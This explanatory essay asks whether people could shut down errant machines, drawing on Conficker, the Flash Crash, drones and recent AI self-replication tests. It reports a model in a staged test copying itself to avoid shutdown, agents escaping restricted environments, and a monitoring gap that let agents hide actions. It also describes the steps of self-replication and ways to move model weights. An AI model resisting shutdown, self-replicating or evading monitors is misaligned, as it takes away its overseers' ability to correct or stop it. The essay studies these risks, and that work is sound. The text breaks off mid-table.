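Anyone could check part of this reply in 2008, because computer worms were already doing all four things. The AI researchers in the 2009 New York Times story mentioned worms that "defy extermination" and could be said to have reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence. Worms do resemble cockroaches in being hard to exterminate mainly because they are numerous and multiply quickly. The comparison is misleading about intelligence, though, since a cockroach can handle far more situations than a worm can.

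### Conficker

The most notorious worm of those years, Conficker, appeared on 21 November 2008. It got into Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed the fix. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security.

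A second version of the worm, released at the end of December, also spread through weak passwords and USB sticks. The sticks carried it onto computers it could not otherwise have reached, including some inside the US government, so keeping a computer off the internet did not fully protect it. The sticks also reinfected many computers that had been cleaned, because people saved their files to a stick, removed the worm from the computer, and then plugged the stick back in.

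Conficker did little except spread and wait for instructions. Each infected computer generated a list of 250 random-looking web addresses a day and tried them to see whether the worm's author had left new instructions. The author needed to register only one of those addresses to take command of millions of computers. But researchers worked out how the worm generated its list and could predict the addresses. An informal alliance of software companies, academics and internet registries, later called the Conficker Working Group, set out to register or block every address before the author could use it.

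The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, under the domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to arrange cooperation with all of them, and largely managed it. But the new version, which had reached nearly a million machines, also let infected computers pass updates directly to each other. In April 2009 these machines began installing a program that frightened people into paying for fake antivirus software. As far as anyone could tell, the author never used Conficker for anything worse.

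The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the alliance. The members thought their biggest success was keeping the worm's author from controlling the infected computers, and their biggest failure was not cleaning those computers. A year after the worm's release, between five and thirteen million computers still had one of its first two versions.

Conficker had no intelligence of its own, so a person had to think of every countermove. Its author followed security researchers' work closely, and the version of late December used a cryptographic method published only in October. The new versions stopped when the author did, and eWEEK's *Conficker* quoted a researcher in 2010 who had seen the gang do nothing for twelve months. Nearly 6.5 million computers still had the worm.

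The case shows that a program can stay on millions of computers for years without understanding anything. It gives much weaker support to another part of the copies reply, that a machine could do this without human help, because a person found the way in and adapted the program when its opponents learned to counter it. Omohundro's robot would have to do both itself.

### Removal against reinfection

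Whether a program like this dies out depends on whether people remove copies faster than new ones appear. Suppose, with invented rates, that ten million copies are running and people remove 20% of them every day. Each percentage in the table is a share of the copies running that morning.

| Removed each day | Newly infected each day | Net change each day | What happens to ten million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
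| 20% | 25% | +5% | They double in about 14 days |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | Their number stays the same |
| 20% | 10% | −10% | The last one goes after about 153 days |
| 20% | 0% | −20% | The last one goes after about 72 days |

In the first row, people remove two million copies on the first day and are still losing. Someone who saw only the number of removals would think the clean-up was going very well.

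One large deletion also matters less than the daily rates. If people could delete half of all the copies at once, they would finish only about a week earlier in the third row. In the first row, the program would make up the loss in two weeks. Even if only one copy survived, growth of 5% a day would bring the number back to ten million in about eleven months, provided there were still enough vulnerable computers.

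The 153 days also depend on people removing the last copies as easily as the first. The number of copies falls below a thousand after 88 days, and removing the rest takes another 65. In practice, these last copies would probably be on the computers that were hardest to find or whose owners cared least, so the removal rate would drop towards the end.

For a while, Conficker resembled the second row of the table. Dark Reading's *Conficker Showdown* reported in 2009 that the number of infected machines had stayed at around six million since the summer, and that the total probably included machines that had been reinfected after a clean-up.

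The number of infected computers did eventually fall, but very slowly. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked infections in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014, using records from servers that defenders had set up at the worm's web addresses to log each infected computer that contacted them. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, apparently because the worm had run out of vulnerable computers. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country but by only 23% a year in the slower ones. Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years.

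A fall of 37% a year is a little over 0.1% a day. At that rate, ten million copies would take more than 34 years to disappear. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there. Cleaning even seemed to happen more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, so much of the fall may have come from people throwing old machines away.

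These figures probably understate what people could do in an emergency. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers ignored the remaining infections because the worm's author could no longer control it. A program doing serious damage would get more attention. But ignoring even Conficker was questionable, because a computer infected with one worm was vulnerable to others. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious program, were also in the Conficker records.

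Nobody knew exactly how many copies of Conficker there were. The records identified computers by their internet addresses, and a German home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, so one computer could look like seven in a week. Dutch subscribers could keep the same address for months. Elsewhere, many computers shared a single address and looked like one. This makes it hard to know when the last copy has gone. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reports that the security firm Trend Micro counted over 2.5 million infections in 2017. That is a total for the year, so it doesn't show that the worm had recovered, but it was certainly still spreading.

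### Millions of switches

The switch-off objection is most plausible for a single machine with one owner. The Conficker worm turned up every day in more than 12,000 separately run networks, according to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of material about it. Every infected computer had a power switch, but the computers belonged to millions of people, most of whom did not know anything was wrong. The worm used little processing power or bandwidth, so they did not see the sudden slowdown that often reveals such programs.

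Turning a computer off doesn't remove a worm, because the worm is still on the disk when the owner turns the computer back on. The owner has to delete the worm and repair the flaw that let it in, or it may return the same day. Conficker made both jobs harder by disabling antivirus products and blocking access to websites that offered help.

Srizbi, a network of infected computers that sent an enormous amount of spam, had something closer to a single switch, but its authors controlled it. In late 2008 internet companies cut off the servers that sent Srizbi its instructions. The infected computers then looked for new instructions at other addresses, which the security firm FireEye and its partners had registered first. This kept Srizbi's authors out for about two weeks, but they regained control when FireEye could no longer afford to register addresses.

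The Conficker Working Group did the same thing on a larger scale and kept it up. In both cases the defenders tried to stop the copies from doing harm without finding them all. This answers the reply about copies for any program that waits for orders. If nobody can give the orders, ten million copies sit idle instead of attacking, though they remain a nuisance and a standing risk.

Cutting off the author would not stop copies of Omohundro's robot, because no author would be directing them. Each copy would have the robot's goal and the ability to pursue it. Separating the copies might make them less effective, since they could not share work or warn each other, but each would still have a reason to spread.

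### Whether an AI of 2008 could have travelled like a worm

Worms of the period were usually well under a megabyte. An infected computer has to send the worm to the next computer, and home internet connections were much slower at sending than at receiving. Even so, at one megabit a second, a reasonable sending speed for a home in 2008, a 100-kilobyte worm would take less than a second to send. That may be partly why Asghari and colleagues did not find faster growth in countries with faster broadband, though they thought differences such as national wealth had probably obscured any effect.

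Nobody knew how large a generally intelligent program would be. A one-gigabyte program would take a little over two hours to send at the same speed, and would just about fit in the memory of an ordinary computer of the time. A 100-gigabyte program would take more than nine days to send, and would not fit in the receiving computer's memory.

The sending time also limits how fast the program can spread. If each copy needs nine days to send another, the number of copies can grow by at most about 11% a day. Removing 20% of the copies each day would wipe it out. The program would also be easier to find than Conficker, since every infected household would have a very slow connection for nine days.

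Universities and large companies had much faster connections. At 100 megabits a second, the same 100 gigabytes would take just over two hours, and some had computers powerful enough to run a very demanding program. A large AI might therefore have moved between a few hundred such sites. But these sites had professional staff who could notice a huge transfer, and each had an owner who could turn the machines off. Shutting down a few hundred sites would be much harder than pulling one plug in one laboratory, especially if the sites were in different countries, but much easier than shutting down ten million home computers.

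The program might also have run in pieces on many small machines. This works well for jobs such as sending spam or guessing passwords, where the pieces rarely need to exchange data, but badly when each step depends on the last. A processor gets data from its own memory in less than a millionth of a second, while a message to a computer in another city takes several thousandths of a second at best. A program spread over home connections might therefore have survived but run very slowly.

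A capable AI could also write a worm instead of becoming one. The worm could be small and simple, and could preserve the AI's access to other computers or collect money to rent better ones. This avoids the problem of the AI program's size, but the AI still has to run somewhere, and people who find that place in time can switch it off. The worm would then remain with no one controlling it, like Conficker after its author had gone.

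Some AI programs of 2008, including strong chess programs, ran on ordinary computers, and anyone could easily copy them. But they could not break into a computer to copy themselves. The AAAI's panel worried about worms that could learn and reason, but these were still hypothetical. Horvitz and Selman knew of no case in which criminals or governments had used AI for such purposes.

Omohundro's robot needed to be intelligent and able to spread, with a program small enough to move between machines. Programs that spread already existed, but they had no intelligence, and the somewhat intelligent programs of the time did not spread.

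### Tests on recent models

By the mid-2020s researchers could test whether an AI system could copy itself. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues split the problem into four abilities: getting resources, copying the model's weights, getting that copy to run on another computer, and keeping it there for a long time. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone with them and the right hardware can run the model. The 86 tasks covered each ability separately, and the researchers concluded that the five models they tested were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

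This list is close to the four steps the chess robot would need, except that an AI system doesn't have to break into a computer if it can rent one. Some of the tasks involved buying computing power from a commercial provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. A rented computer is easy to get into, but the provider can shut it off, and probably will if the bills go unpaid.

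The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since repeated some of these tests on newer models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The models were best at getting money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on other computers and staying there. AISI thought the models were still "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where a system has to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

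Having to complete several steps in sequence lowers a system's chance of success. If it has a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it completes all four only 13% of the time. That is reassuring if it gets one attempt, but with ten attempts it would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the first failure alerts somebody.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from Palisade Research, reports that a model small enough for consumer hardware copied itself through a chain of four computers on three continents without human help after the first instruction. The success rate of the leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. The commercial models in the test had no access to their own weights, so they installed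 a different model on the target computer. For them, the 81% measures skill at breaking in and setting up a model, and no commercial model escaped.

The test computers also had weak defences, and the researchers told the models which ones to attack. Palisade built a simulator to extend the results to an unlimited supply of such computers. In the simulation, one model produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which means the number doubled about every 53 minutes if growth was steady. Palisade called this an upper limit, and the simulation leaves out most of the factors that made the difference in the removal example.

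In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who took no part in the study, pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new computer would be conspicuous. A large AI would have faced the same difficulty in 2008. Faster networks have reduced the difficulty but not removed it, and it is much less of a problem for small models.

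The most recent of these experiments focused on small models. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, looked at cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A model with nine billion weights got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them all in order. Larger models completed the whole sequence, but The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* noted that they did so only in simplified tests from which the researchers had removed some of the security steps. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

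They also described two ways for such a program to move its weights. It could carry them from device to device, or each new copy could download them from a public website. Downloading avoids the slow upload that would have held back a large AI in 2008. Defenders could block the website, although anyone can put popular weights on another one.

These tests all measure ability, because researchers told the models to copy themselves. Omohundro claimed that a machine would do it unasked, and AISI had seen no evidence of a model attempting this spontaneously. The nearest case in Futurism's article is a simulated test in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after learning that someone was about to shut it down. Researchers had set up that situation, so it is weaker evidence than an attempt in ordinary use would be, but it is closer to what Omohundro predicted than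 a test in which someone tells the model to copy itself.

Zhou and Freeman wrote that a program on such devices would be hard to shut down because there is "no centralized point to shut off", but that it might take days to double. If it doubled every three days, it would take about two months to spread from one device to a million. That might give manufacturers enough time to repair the flaws it used, if someone noticed it early. But it would handle unfamiliar devices better than Conficker did, so a single repair might not stop it. Few owners think to check the ovens and television boxes it would run on, and people would have to remove more than a quarter of the copies every day to make their number fall.

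## Whether people could do without the system

The dependence reply is that an operator who could stop every copy of a program might still leave it running because too many people need what it does. This applies less to a television box, which hardly anyone would miss for a day.

### Where the reply came from

A well-known version of the reply comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, an American mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. It appears in his manifesto, which The New York Times and The Washington Post published under duress in 1995 to try to end his attacks. Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and named Kaczynski only on the next page.

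Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read Kaczynski's passage in 1998, in a partial preprint of the book that Kurzweil gave him in a hotel bar. He began handing friends the book and watching them discover who had written the passage. Joy (2000) reprinted it near the beginning of *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

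People were still sharing the essay at the end of the decade. In the Slashdot thread on The New York Times story of July 2009, a comment headed "Old news" linked to it, called Joy "a much better writer", and got the top score of five. An MIT course kept a copy with its debate materials in spring 2009, and a University of Texas course included it in its readings in 2011. These examples don't show how many people got the reply from Joy, but it appears early in his very long essay.

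Kaczynski began by supposing that computer scientists had built machines able to do everything better than people. He thought people might gradually come to depend on the machines so much that they had to accept whatever the machines decided. He did not suggest that people would deliberately hand over power or that the machines would seize it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until nobody could understand the decisions needed to keep the system running. By then, people would be so dependent on the machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

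Kaczynski presented that last line as something that may happen, though it sounds like a prediction when read on its own. He then considered a future in which people keep control of the machines, but only a tiny elite controls the large ones.

He also combined two different losses. People who turn the machines off lose what the machines were producing, and they may already have lost the ability to produce it themselves. Losing the output for a while need not be a disaster if somebody can still do the job by hand.

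### Why the machine need not be clever

Kaczynski assumed far more capable machines than his reply requires. A machine that resists, hides or argues has to do something to stay on, but here it only has to be useful. People do the rest. Suppose a power company buys a program to balance supply and demand on its grid:

1. In the first year, twelve engineers still know how to do the job and could take over within an hour.
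2. The program does it better and more cheaply, so the company does not replace engineers who leave.
3. Factories and hospitals adjust to the steadier supply and get rid of some of their own generators.
4. After ten years, switching the program off would cause a blackout.

The program could be the same in the tenth year as in the first. It has no goal of staying on and no model of its owners, and nobody had to plan the result. An engineer who tested only the program would find nothing new, because the change is in the company and its customers.

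The Slashdot commenter who worried about small specialised AIs imagined several power companies handing their grids to them. The programs would follow whatever values the companies' bosses chose, and might sell power elsewhere for more money when local users needed it. Another commenter wrote that people were increasingly dependent on computers to control cars, airliners, weapons and utilities, and that networking those computers increased the damage a design flaw could do.

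The second commenter thought these issues "probably shouldn't be mixed in with the AI debate". They have little to do with intelligence, but the claim that people can always switch off a misbehaving machine also applies to grid software, where it may be harder to defend than for a robot in a laboratory.

The AAAI's panel did not treat growing dependence on machines as a threat. Horvitz and Selman listed "a natural increase of reliance on automation" among the developments in their field, alongside the growing number of real-world applications. The panel was sceptical about a large-scale loss of control, but people can become dependent even on machines they fully control.

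A clever machine could deliberately make itself harder to do without. The blogger at Conscious Entities imagined an automatic paper-clip factory that loses production whenever its owner shuts it down. The factory might reorganise its work so that any stoppage would be catastrophic, and make sure the owner knew. The blogger conceded that this was perhaps a bit fanciful in practice. The scenario also requires the machine to foresee being shut down, as the anticipation reply does, whereas people can come to depend on a system that has no foresight.

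### The operator's sum

Suppose an operator runs a system that has a 1% chance of containing a fault that will cause a $10 billion loss if the system stays on. The expected loss from leaving it on is $100 million. Switching it off would certainly cause an outage costing $500 million, so the operator leaves it on.

This operator may be doing what is best for everyone, unlike an official who fears blame for using an override. He should switch the system off only when the chance of a fault is above 5%. If people come to depend on it more, so that an outage would cost $2 billion, he should wait until the chance is above 20%. Once an outage would cost more than $10 billion, which is the situation Kaczynski meant by "suicide", he should leave the system on even if he is certain it is faulty.

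The calculation changes if different people bear the two losses. If the owner pays for the whole outage but only $1 billion of the damage from a fault, it is in his interest to leave the system on until the chance of a fault is above 50%, while his customers and neighbours would want it switched off at 5%.

The operator may also be able to stop the system briefly instead of for good. If the $500 million outage consists of ten days at $50 million a day, he could switch the system off for one day to look for a fault. The 1% chance that he finds one and has to pay for the other nine days adds an average of $4.5 million. The check therefore costs $54.5 million on average, well below the $100 million he risks by doing nothing. This works only if a day is long enough to find a fault and the system can restart without trouble.

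### Backups and manual procedures

The strongest answer to the objection that people depend too much on the system to switch it off is that they can make an outage less harmful. After asking about landing planes with pencil and paper, Conscious Entities suggested backup systems, "dumber but adequate substitutes", and ways to take important tools away from the central AI and use them by hand. In the invented example, each of these measures means that the operator should switch the system off at a lower probability of a fault.

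| What people can fall back on | Cost of an outage | Switch off if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500 million | 5% |
| Staff who can do half the work by hand | $250 million | 2.5% |
| A simpler system that does nine tenths of the work | $50 million | 0.5% |

With a 1% chance of a fault, the operator switches the system off only in the last row, where the backup makes doing so worthwhile. The backup does not make the main system safer or the switch easier to reach.

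A Slashdot commenter who worked in a medical laboratory wrote that when robots break, everything halts, which is immensely expensive. A laboratory run by people, the commenter wrote, can always get something done, even if the electricity or the computer network fails. The panel wanted smoother transitions between automated reasoning and human control, which would also help people keep working when a system fails.

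Backups cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. The simpler backup system in the table saves $50 million on average each time the operator faces a 1% chance of a fault, because he can pay $50 million for an outage instead of facing an expected loss of $100 million. If this happens once in ten years, the backup is worth about $5 million a year, and an owner who spends $8 million a year on it would save money by scrapping it. So the more reliable a system seems, the more likely its owner is to get rid of whatever would let people do without it.

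Staff also forget how to do a job they never practise. A manual procedure may be far too slow for the work a machine has taken over, as traders on Wall Street found in May 2010.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The stock market crash of 6 May 2010, often called the Flash Crash, involved automated systems that people already relied on. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it together and published their official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) included an edited summary.

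Share prices were already falling that day amid worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and sold the contracts in 20 minutes. The company had made a similar sale before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

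High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, probably bought the first of these contracts. They soon began selling, often to each other. This increased the trading volume, which made the mutual fund's program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. By 2:45:28 the E-Mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and very few buyers were left.

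None of this required a program to malfunction. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the official report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". The Slashdot commenter had worried about this kind of interaction between simple programs nine months earlier.

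The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-Minis trade, then stopped the market for five seconds. Its computers do this automatically when a chain of orders would move the price too far, which for the E-Mini meant more than 6 index points in either direction. As Kirilenko and colleagues explain, traders can submit, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place. The exchange then holds an auction to find a new starting price, as it does at the start of each trading day.

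Selling pressure eased during those five seconds and buyers became more interested. When trading restarted, the price steadied, then began to rise. The exchange had stopped the market in which all the programs traded, so nobody had to work out which of them was causing the trouble. It had not switched off the mutual fund's program, which kept selling until about 2:51 as prices recovered.

One crash isn't enough to prove that the pause ended the fall, because low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. But in slides from later that month, SEC and CFTC (2010) said the rebound began with the pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, though its members warned that five seconds might be too short after a big news event.

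Trading in individual shares went less well, even though many firms had pauses of their own. Their systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could check whether the data were wrong and how much money the firm might lose. This was sensible for each firm, but a significant number of them withdrew from the market, and some shares had almost no buyers. Other firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the shares. Many trades went through at absurd prices, from a penny a share or less to as much as $100,000.

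In the flash crash, the reply that people would depend on a system too much to switch it off was right on a small scale. The market relied on automated traders to provide buyers, and when many of these traders stopped at once, people could not replace them. In a June 2010 survey cited in slides for *The Flash Crash*, over 80% of US retail advisers blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" for that day's volatility. The survey measures opinion, but people's inability to replace the automated traders supports the claim of overreliance on computer systems.

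The harm was also unusually easy to reverse, unlike that of a plane crash. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

Within weeks, regulators responded with a trial scheme. If a share's price moved by 10% in five minutes, all US markets would together pause trading in it for five minutes. A seller could then no longer keep trading in one market while buyers had stopped in all the others.

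All these programs were narrow systems, and people could halt the E-Mini market because engineers had designed the halt beforehand. It also helped that people can manage without E-Mini trading for five seconds. Trading already stopped for 15 minutes every day for maintenance. Conscious Entities discussed a similar idea for AI, a scheduled daily interruption that would teach a system to wind down its work safely and give its users regular practice at managing without it.

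### Pauses in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI was also stopping some of its AI work at its own expense. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, OpenAI said its largest planned run of such training would stay on hold while it did smaller tests, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

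OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" and that its new safeguards would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Work on customer products continued throughout the pause.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways to reach the live internet through flaws OpenAI had not known about, and OpenAI then fixed those flaws. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause had lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training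 after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI also resumed "internal inference", running the models for its own purposes.

OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in its internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified the fixes.

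These pauses are good evidence that an owner will sometimes stop valuable work and accept the loss, but much weaker evidence that a dependent society could do the same. Stopping a model's training delays a future product without taking away anything the public already relies on. The pause in internal inference is a closer comparison, since OpenAI's staff probably had to do some of their work without their best models for 11 days. A dependent society would have to switch off a model that hospitals, banks and power companies were already using, and many of the people harmed by the outage would have had no say in the decision.

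OpenAI's rule for serious alerts would be hard to apply to such a system. OpenAI wrote in an August 2026 post that its teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. If one such alert in a hundred were real, and ignoring a real one led to a $10 billion loss, pausing would be worthwhile whenever it cost less than $100 million. A short break in a training run would probably cost less than that. An air traffic control centre could not follow the same rule unless it had another way to land the planes already in the air.

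## The test applied to machines of the time

The last of the five questions about a shutdown is whether people can bear the loss. The answers to all five vary a great deal between machines, so this section examines three examples from the period: Rybka, the leading chess program; PR2, a robot that could open doors and plug itself in; and the Predator and Reaper drones that the US Air Force flew over Afghanistan. The New York Times mentioned the robot and the drones in the opening lines of its 2009 story about worried scientists.

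### Rybka

Omohundro's example was a chess robot, so the obvious real comparison is Rybka, the best chess program in 2008, the year he gave his talk. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Rybka*, the program, written mainly by the strong chess player Vasik Rajlich, dominated computer chess from 2007 until 2010. The official 2008 results table, *16th World Computer Chess Championship*, from the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), shows Rybka scoring eight points out of nine in a field of ten, running on a cluster of computers with 40 processor cores. The ICGA disqualified Rybka from all its championships in 2011, and Hiarcs now holds the 2008 title, but this doesn't change what Rybka could do.

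Rybka represented a chessboard and very little else. In the *Rybka Read Me File* (2005), which a user named "ludicrous" posted on a computer-chess forum, Rajlich explained that the program stored the board as one bit, a 0 or 1, for each square. A program can keep one such map for the white pawns and another for the black knights. Rybka searched ahead through possible moves and scored the resulting positions in fractions of a pawn. ChessBase's *Rybka 3.0* (2008) describes a newer method, in which the program played many very fast games against itself and reported how often each side won. In one position it gave White an expected score of 65.3% after one reply and 60.6% after another. These forecasts extended to the end of the game but covered nothing outside it.

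Rybka ran inside a separate front end, which drew the board for the user and exchanged text messages with the engine. The *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006) lists the messages that engines of this type could receive. They covered the position, the moves so far, the time on both clocks, how long to search, and settings such as how much memory to use. The front end could also send the opponent's name, title and rating, and whether the opponent was a person or a computer, which is the closest the list comes to information about people.

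Rybka sent back its best move and some details of its search. At the world championship, a person played the move on a real board. The ICGA's *Rules For The 15th World Computer-Chess Championship*, which governed the 2007 event, allowed the operator to enter moves, give the program the clock times it requested and synchronise its clock. The operator needed permission even to check whether the program was still running. So Rybka could affect the room only by proposing a move for its operator to play.

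Such an engine was easy to stop. It ended its search and sent the best move it had found when it received the message "stop", and it closed when it received "quit". The front end killed the engine if it failed to answer the first message in time. Rybka 3 also let users run a second copy of the engine beside the first, and ChessBase told them they could "simply close" the second copy to end this arrangement.

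If someone had closed Rybka during a championship game, its clock would have kept running, and it could have lost on time. A loss like this gives Omohundro's robot a reason to resist being switched off. But Rybka's search compared only chess moves, so it couldn't select an action to prevent a shutdown.

Rybka was harmless because of what Rajlich had written, not because the computer prevented it from doing harm. On Windows, an engine of this type was an ordinary program, and its author could have added code that ignored "quit" or copied the program to another folder. Conficker's author did much worse on the same operating system.

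Nobody could have stopped every copy of the chess program Rybka at once, because ChessBase sold it on DVD and it ran on many people's computers. But each owner could stop their own copy, and had no reason to care about the others because they did not spread or work together.

### PR2

Willow Garage, a Silicon Valley company, built the PR2. Meeussen, Wise and colleagues (2010) presented the project at a robotics conference in the paper *Autonomous Door Opening and Plugging In with a Personal Robot*. The paper has seventeen authors, which suggests how much work it took to get a robot to open a door and plug itself in.

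Popular Science (2009) reported that PR2 used cameras and range-finding lasers to get around an office that met US standards for disabled access. The lack of stairs and round doorknobs made this easier. The engineers had programmed the robot to avoid locked doors and go on to an outlet it could reach. The magazine quoted a scientist as saying, "Now they can escape and fend for themselves."

Unplugging this robot would not turn it off, because it ran on a battery and used the wall outlet only to recharge. To stop it at once, its owner had to stop its program or disconnect the battery. If he only unplugged it, it might later have driven to another outlet and plugged itself in again, and anyone watching could easily have taken this for resistance.

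In Memphis, Omohundro had warned that an intelligent machine would "treat any barriers as problems to solve". PR2 did get around locked doors, but its engineers had anticipated them and programmed its response. It would have done the same whether somebody had locked a door by accident or to keep it from power. If its owner had locked every door that led to an outlet, its battery would have run down.

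Unlike Rybka, PR2 could move around a building and operate a door. Rybka could compare long sequences of actions and choose the best, but only on a chessboard. Omohundro's robot needs both kinds of ability, but combining PR2 and Rybka would still not have produced it, because neither contained any representation of an owner who might decide to switch the machine off.

### Predators and Reapers

The Predator was less independent than its reputation suggested. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* into the loss of one in July 2011 describes how people flew it. A crew at the airfield launched it, then handed it over to a crew in the United States, who controlled it by satellite. One person flew it and another operated the cameras and weapons, which could include two Hellfire missiles.

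The crew could reach the aircraft only through a data link, so they could not switch it off if the link failed. An aircraft that shut down whenever it lost the link would fall on whatever was below it. The designers therefore gave it a routine to follow without a pilot. The Predator in the 2011 inquiry had a pre-programmed "Emergency Mission" to fly back to base.

On 25 April 2006, a pilot in Arizona deliberately set off a similar routine while flying a Predator B, the type the Air Force calls the Reaper, on a patrol of the southern US border. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) explains that he switched from one control console to another without using the checklist and shut off the fuel by mistake, which stopped the engine.

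The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. In his statement in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, he said he then shut down the ground terminal that carried his signals. This should have made the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set course until someone restored contact. Without engine power, it kept descending and crashed within 100 yards of a house. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

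The pilot cut the signal because he wanted the aircraft to keep flying, even though doing so looks like switching the aircraft off. He had already shut off the engine by accident, and that caused the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to prevent accidental engine shutdowns. It also wanted a way to restart the engine after a lost link, and suggested that the aircraft might do this by itself. These recommendations are sensible for an aircraft, but they would also make it harder to switch off. The investigators had good reasons for wanting that, and those reasons did not depend on any machine having goals of its own.

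The routines did not always work. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) describes a Predator that lost contact in May 2009, did not return to base and was never found. The Predator in the 2011 inquiry was carrying a Hellfire missile when its crew stopped receiving data from it. The crew followed their checklist and muted their own command link, presumably so that the aircraft would start its emergency mission, but it did not fly home. Three minutes after losing contact, they asked air traffic controllers to look for it on radar. The controllers could not find it, so it may already have crashed. The investigators could not establish the cause.

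On 13 September 2009, the crew of a U.S. Air Force Reaper drone lost control of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it kept flying on a course that would take it out of the country, according to the Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) adds that the drone was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and that repeated attempts to regain control had failed. The Air Force sent an F-15E fighter, and its pilot shot the drone down with a Sidewinder missile. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* called this the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant drone. The wreck hit a mountainside, and the Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries.

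In this real case from the period, operators could not switch off an armed machine. They knew at once that something was wrong, decided to act, and were willing to lose the aircraft. The Reaper did nothing to stop them, but the switch depended on a link that no longer worked, so the aircraft kept flying. The Air Force's announcement gave no reason for the loss of control.

The Reaper case also shows that a switch may fail to reach even one computer. People usually asked whether it could reach a program copied onto thousands, which was too narrow a question. The Air Force succeeded because it had another way to stop the aircraft, one that did not depend on the link or on the Reaper responding to commands. The decision would have been much harder over a city, where the wreckage might have fallen on people.

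### The machines compared

In the table, "yes" always favours the person with the switch. Drones have two rows because their answers depend so much on the link. The superintelligence in the table is one whose goal conflicts with being switched off. The answers for it and for Omohundro's robot follow from what people assumed about them, so they are not evidence that anyone could build either.

| Machine | Leaves the switch alone? | Do people notice in time? | Does the operator act? | Does the switch reach every copy? | Can people bear the loss? |
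|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the owner's computer | Yes |
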